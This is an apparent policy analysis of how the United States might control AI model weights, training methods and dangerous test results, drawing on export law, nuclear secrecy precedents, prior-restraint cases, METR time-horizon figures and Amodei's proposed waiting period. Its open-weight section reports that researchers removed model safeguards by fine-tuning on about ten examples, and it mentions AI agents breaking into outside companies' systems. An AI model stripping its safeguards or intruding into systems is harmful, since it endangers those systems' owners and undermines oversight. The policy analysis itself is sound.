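Developers improve models with better algorithms as well as more computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold by itself. One idea can therefore equal nearly two years of ordinary progress, and an engineer can explain it in a conversation.

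The proposing party might be a company that wants to brief a foreign partner, or a researcher who wants to publish. It is unclear who could judge the request. The Energy Department runs weapons laboratories whose scientists can read a paper on warheads and recognise which details are sensitive. For AI, CAISI tests finished models, but the people who best understand new training methods mostly work for the companies that would apply.

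Export rules can cover unpublished methods as technology, but they exempt published work. A company denied permission to share a method with one foreign partner might therefore be free to publish it. Closing that gap would mean restricting publication, which raises the hardest constitutional questions. Other laboratories would also rediscover many of the methods, and engineers would take them to new jobs.

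### Test results that reveal a dangerous capability

Suppose a company finds that its unreleased model can break into a widely used operating system. The company might want to warn the software's maker, tell Britain's AISI or publish the finding. It would submit the proposed disclosure for approval, and the best agency to judge it would depend on the subject. The NSA knows most about cyberattacks and the Energy Department about nuclear weapons, but no single agency is as obvious a choice for biology.

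The government can classify the results of its own tests, and its rules for sharing classified information with allies then apply. It has no similar authority over a company's results, unless they contain nuclear weapon design information.

Officials could separate the conclusion of a model evaluation from its method, as the information barriers designed for warhead inspections do. A developer could then tell allies that a model exceeded a danger threshold without sending the prompts or attack code that proved it, and would need approval only to release the method.

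Once a model is on sale, anyone can rerun many of the tests, so keeping a result secret helps mainly before release. An approval requirement could also suppress warnings, because a company might cite it to keep an embarrassing result quiet. An American rule could not stop AISI from publishing its own findings. The government could most easily control those findings by keeping models away from AISI, but it would then lose a second set of testers.

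### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Congress was able to make weapon data secret from creation because government laboratories and their contractors produced most of it, while private companies produce most knowledge about advanced AI. These companies employ many foreign nationals, sell to customers around the world and compete with Chinese firms that publish comparable models. A rule that made their research secret from creation would immediately put thousands of employees in possession of state secrets, and some would lose access to their own work.

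Secrecy is more important for model weights than for many weapon documents. A company that has the weights needs only enough chips to run them, whereas a country with a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can track.

The comparison is strongest for the best unreleased models, which exist as a few closely guarded files. The number of people involved may also be manageable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the most advanced research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

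Encryption is a closer precedent than nuclear weapons for widely understood AI methods. Until 1996 the United States regulated exports of commercial encryption as weapons, although academics and companies in many countries were working on it. The government then moved most commercial encryption to the looser rules for commercial goods. Officials who tried to control widely understood AI methods would face much the same pressure to loosen the rules.

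### The dispute over open weights

The main argument for putting conditions on publishing weights is that publication is permanent. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note that developers cannot recall published weights and that users can remove safeguards through further training. Under their proposal, developers could publish more capable models only with credible evidence that they can control the risks. They also note that, when they wrote, one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

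Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction can push users towards smugglers, offshore providers and unmonitored tools. Gomes argues that it can also leave poorer countries dependent on a few foreign companies, since only 30 countries host public cloud regions with AI chips. Closed models also share some of the weakness of open ones, according to Gomes. In one experiment, researchers removed the safeguards of both an open and a closed model with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service.

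The experiment shows that closed models are vulnerable when the developer lets customers retrain them. But the developer can withdraw that service or monitor it for abuse, and it can do neither once it has published the weights. Gomes's point about displacement is stronger, because it applies to any restriction that leaves users without a legal alternative.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the disagreement in terms of time. Withholding a model delays attackers and defenders until each group finds an adequate substitute. The chance that a group has found one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which it finds substitutes. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

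After a year of withholding, an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Publishing at the start would have raised both chances to 100 per cent, a larger gain for the defender. However, publication helps petty criminals most, because they have almost no other way to get such a model. Commey therefore does not conclude that publishing is better. The rates are assumptions, and changing them changes the ranking of policies.

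In the model, a head start for trusted defenders also works only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need three months on average and attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate, a 30-day head start succeeds about 27 per cent of the time and a 90-day one about 57 per cent. A short review period may therefore protect few systems unless defenders can move quickly.

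The effect of a control on American weights depends on how capable the best model published elsewhere is. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a joint test by AISI and CAISI in July of Moonshot's open model Kimi K3. On 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20. In a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison measures capability, and ordinary customers would get less from the closed models.

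On this evidence, controlling the weights of the strongest American models would have kept some people from getting a real capability in July. The benefit shrinks as open models improve, so a control should lapse for any capability that published models already provide. The 4E091 rule had a similar exemption, but it measured models by the number of operations used to train them. Testing what each model can do would be harder but would measure the actual risk more closely.

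### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb article

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect this to protect some parts of AI more than others. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to publish his encryption program. Courts treated his source code as speech because people read it to exchange ideas, but the appeal court did not extend that view to object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights resemble object code, so Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect them, but probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss.

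The closest precedent for controlling the algorithms is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The Progressive, a magazine, planned to print an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop publication, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it. A newspaper then published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court decided whether the law could make privately developed ideas secret.

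The case gives limited support to a secrecy rule for AI research. Under the 1971 Pentagon Papers standard, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher doubted that it could show this for AI, because nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction. AI agents have since broken into outside companies' systems, which gives officials more evidence, but a judge would still understand the danger of a hydrogen bomb far more easily. The newspaper's letter also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little once others have the information.

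Licensing a model's release would face a lower barrier. If a court considered the licence a restraint on speech, Mark and Scher say, the scheme would need four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic offered little of this. Export law in general is weak on the third point, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies. Companies can still raise constitutional claims. A new law could give applicants a quick appeal to a judge with security clearance.

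A scheme that restricted models for what they do, regardless of the ideas they express, might not need these safeguards. In 2008 a court let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof of a planned attack. On that reasoning, restricting models because they could help with biological weapons would be easier to defend than restricting them out of a general fear that AI will escape human control.

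### Whether Congress must act

Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has general authority to license AI models. The Supreme Court requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. These rulings affect domestic licensing more than transfers abroad, since Congress has expressly authorised Commerce to control exports of emerging technologies. Without a new law, a narrow rule on exporting weights might survive a legal challenge, but a rule on releasing models within the United States probably would not.

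Congress could build on the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four co-sponsors from both parties introduced it on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*. The bill's full title mentions risk oversight, transparency, independent evaluation and reporting.

### What delay costs

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Civil nuclear approvals took nine months on average in the latest published figures. At METR's reported rate, time horizons would double 2.5 times during a review of that length, growing nearly sixfold.

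| Delay | Example | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Longest government review under the June 2026 order | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 62 days | Average commercial export licence in 2025 | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | Limit for commercial licences, before pauses | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | Average civil nuclear approval in fiscal year 2020 | 2.5 | 5.7 times |

The longest time horizon METR measured for a public model was 27 hours. If the trend continues, it would reach about 153 hours, or nearly four working weeks, after nine months. METR's tasks are largely software work, so a time horizon nearly six times as long does not show that models become six times as dangerous.

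While officials review a model, better ones come out, so the developer loses sales and the ally receives an outdated model. The security benefit of refusing approval also shrinks as foreign developers catch up. Reactor designs age far more slowly, which is partly why nuclear exporters could tolerate such delays.

Rule-making is also slow enough that a capability threshold set today could cover almost every new model by the time the rule takes effect. Mark and Scher estimate that a major rule can spend up to 90 days with the White House budget office, 30 to 180 days in public comment and another 90 days back at the budget office. They say approval for application forms can take 208 days, though the steps they list for it add up to 268. However, rules on military or foreign affairs can skip public comment, and BIS's rule on remote access to chips took effect three days after its release. An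 export rule could therefore keep pace with new models more easily than domestic licensing, but outsiders would have less chance to find its mistakes.

### A published holding category

The export rules already contain an alternative to private letters. In 2012 BIS created a holding category, numbered 0Y521, for new items that should be controlled but are not yet on its list. Commerce needs the agreement of Defense and State to add an item, and it publishes each addition. Exporters then need a licence to send the item to any country except Canada, and the listing expires after a year unless BIS extends it. In 2020 BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images.

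If Commerce had used this category for Anthropic's models in June, two other departments would have had to agree and the restriction would have had an end date. The process may be too slow for an emergency, when a model may already be in use around the world, so Commerce could first send a letter that lapses after, say, 30 days unless State and Defense agree to a published listing. The category would not settle whether using a model remotely is an export, so it suits model weights better than chatbots.

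### Outside assessors for the 2026 order

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the executive order on reviewing unreleased models. The working framework is secret. The NSA helps to set the classified test and its director decides which models meet it, so nobody outside checks for errors. Under the first change, research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the standards, though officials would still make the final decision. Under the second, the government's standards institute would publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

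An extra assessor takes time, and the order allows only 30 days. The federation answers that these centres already have secure facilities, trained staff and government contracts. Their independence is a more serious concern, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them. In the error model, a second reviewer helps only if it does not copy the first. The centres do not depend on AI companies for money, which protects them from one kind of pressure. Publishing the partner criteria would let outsiders check at least part of the process.

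### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for a law governing companies at the forefront of AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*; summarised in Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). Companies would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, accept outside tests and give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. A much more capable model could not be used to help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

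Unusually, the waiting period ends automatically unless the agency extends it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). The plan also covers internal use, which closes a gap in the current review of nearly finished models.

Some critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". The opposite objection, that the plan is too strict because Chinese companies would not have to wait, matters more for an approval requirement. Amodei replies that stopping altogether would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so he would combine a limited wait with controls on chips and on China's remote use of data centres. This works only while the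 American lead is longer than the wait. The plan also gives a regulator the power to block, with no stated requirement that a second agency agree and little detail on who may send a model to an ally.

### Access guarantees for allies

When Anthropic's models went offline in June, customers in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access, use open models, run models on their own computers and pool resources with neighbours. The guarantees would limit the approving government's power to reverse its decision.

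No president is likely to promise that an ally can keep using a model after officials find a serious danger in it. But Washington could guarantee a procedure instead, with notice, written reasons and a named official to hear the ally's case. It could also let the ally keep using an older model in the meantime, as Anthropic's customers did in June. The ally would still need a fallback. Open models are the obvious one, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that they are more exposed to political decisions than many people assume.

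### Information rules in a treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest controls. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would create an international division to classify sensitive AI research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They would ban prohibited research, along with funding, teaching or publishing it. No agency could approve sharing a prohibited method, so this part would work like the ban on sharing Restricted Data, but without the exceptions for allies.

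A treaty cannot override the First Amendment, so an American court would still apply its test for prior restraint to the ban on publishing. Enforcement would also be difficult, because inspectors cannot observe ideas the way they can count chips. Scher and colleagues answer that few people have the necessary skills, and interviews, whistleblowers, checks on researchers' jobs and auditors inside risky organisations could reveal much of the work. They accept that these powers could help an authoritarian government, but think an uncontrolled race would concentrate far more power among a few people. Their case depends on the danger being as great as they believe, and they concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign.

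### Choosing the five features

The most defensible requirement would cover few transfers and set short deadlines. It would exclude training methods, which have the strongest free speech protection and which the government has the least expertise in. If agencies miss the deadline on a transfer of model weights, the transfer should stay blocked, because a mistaken release can't be undone, but the case should go automatically to more senior officials so that no agency can stall it. If they miss the deadline on test results, the speaker should be free to share them, as the courts' demand for prompt decisions suggests. A company should always be able to warn the people whose systems are at risk.

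The time limits below are illustrative. They keep the longest ordinary review well under half a doubling.

| Feature | Copies of weights sent abroad | Foreign partners' access to a model with fewer safeguards | Methods behind a dangerous test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The developer | The developer, with a list of named partners | The company or institute that holds the result |
| Who reviews | Commerce, with the concurrence of State and Defense and technical advice from CAISI and the NSA | Commerce and State jointly, after consulting the NSA | The agency with the expertise, together with one responsible for defence, such as CISA for cyberattacks |
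| Risk standard | No unreasonable risk beyond what published models already create | The benefit to the ally's defence outweighs the risk of theft or misuse | The government must show that disclosure would cause specific, serious harm |
| Silence rule | Blocked, but the case goes to a higher official after 30 days | Approved after 14 days, and any later withdrawal needs reasons | Free to share after 14 days, with immediate warnings to those at risk |
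| Who settles disagreement | A named White House official within 10 days, then the President | The same official, after hearing the ally | A judge with access to the secret evidence |
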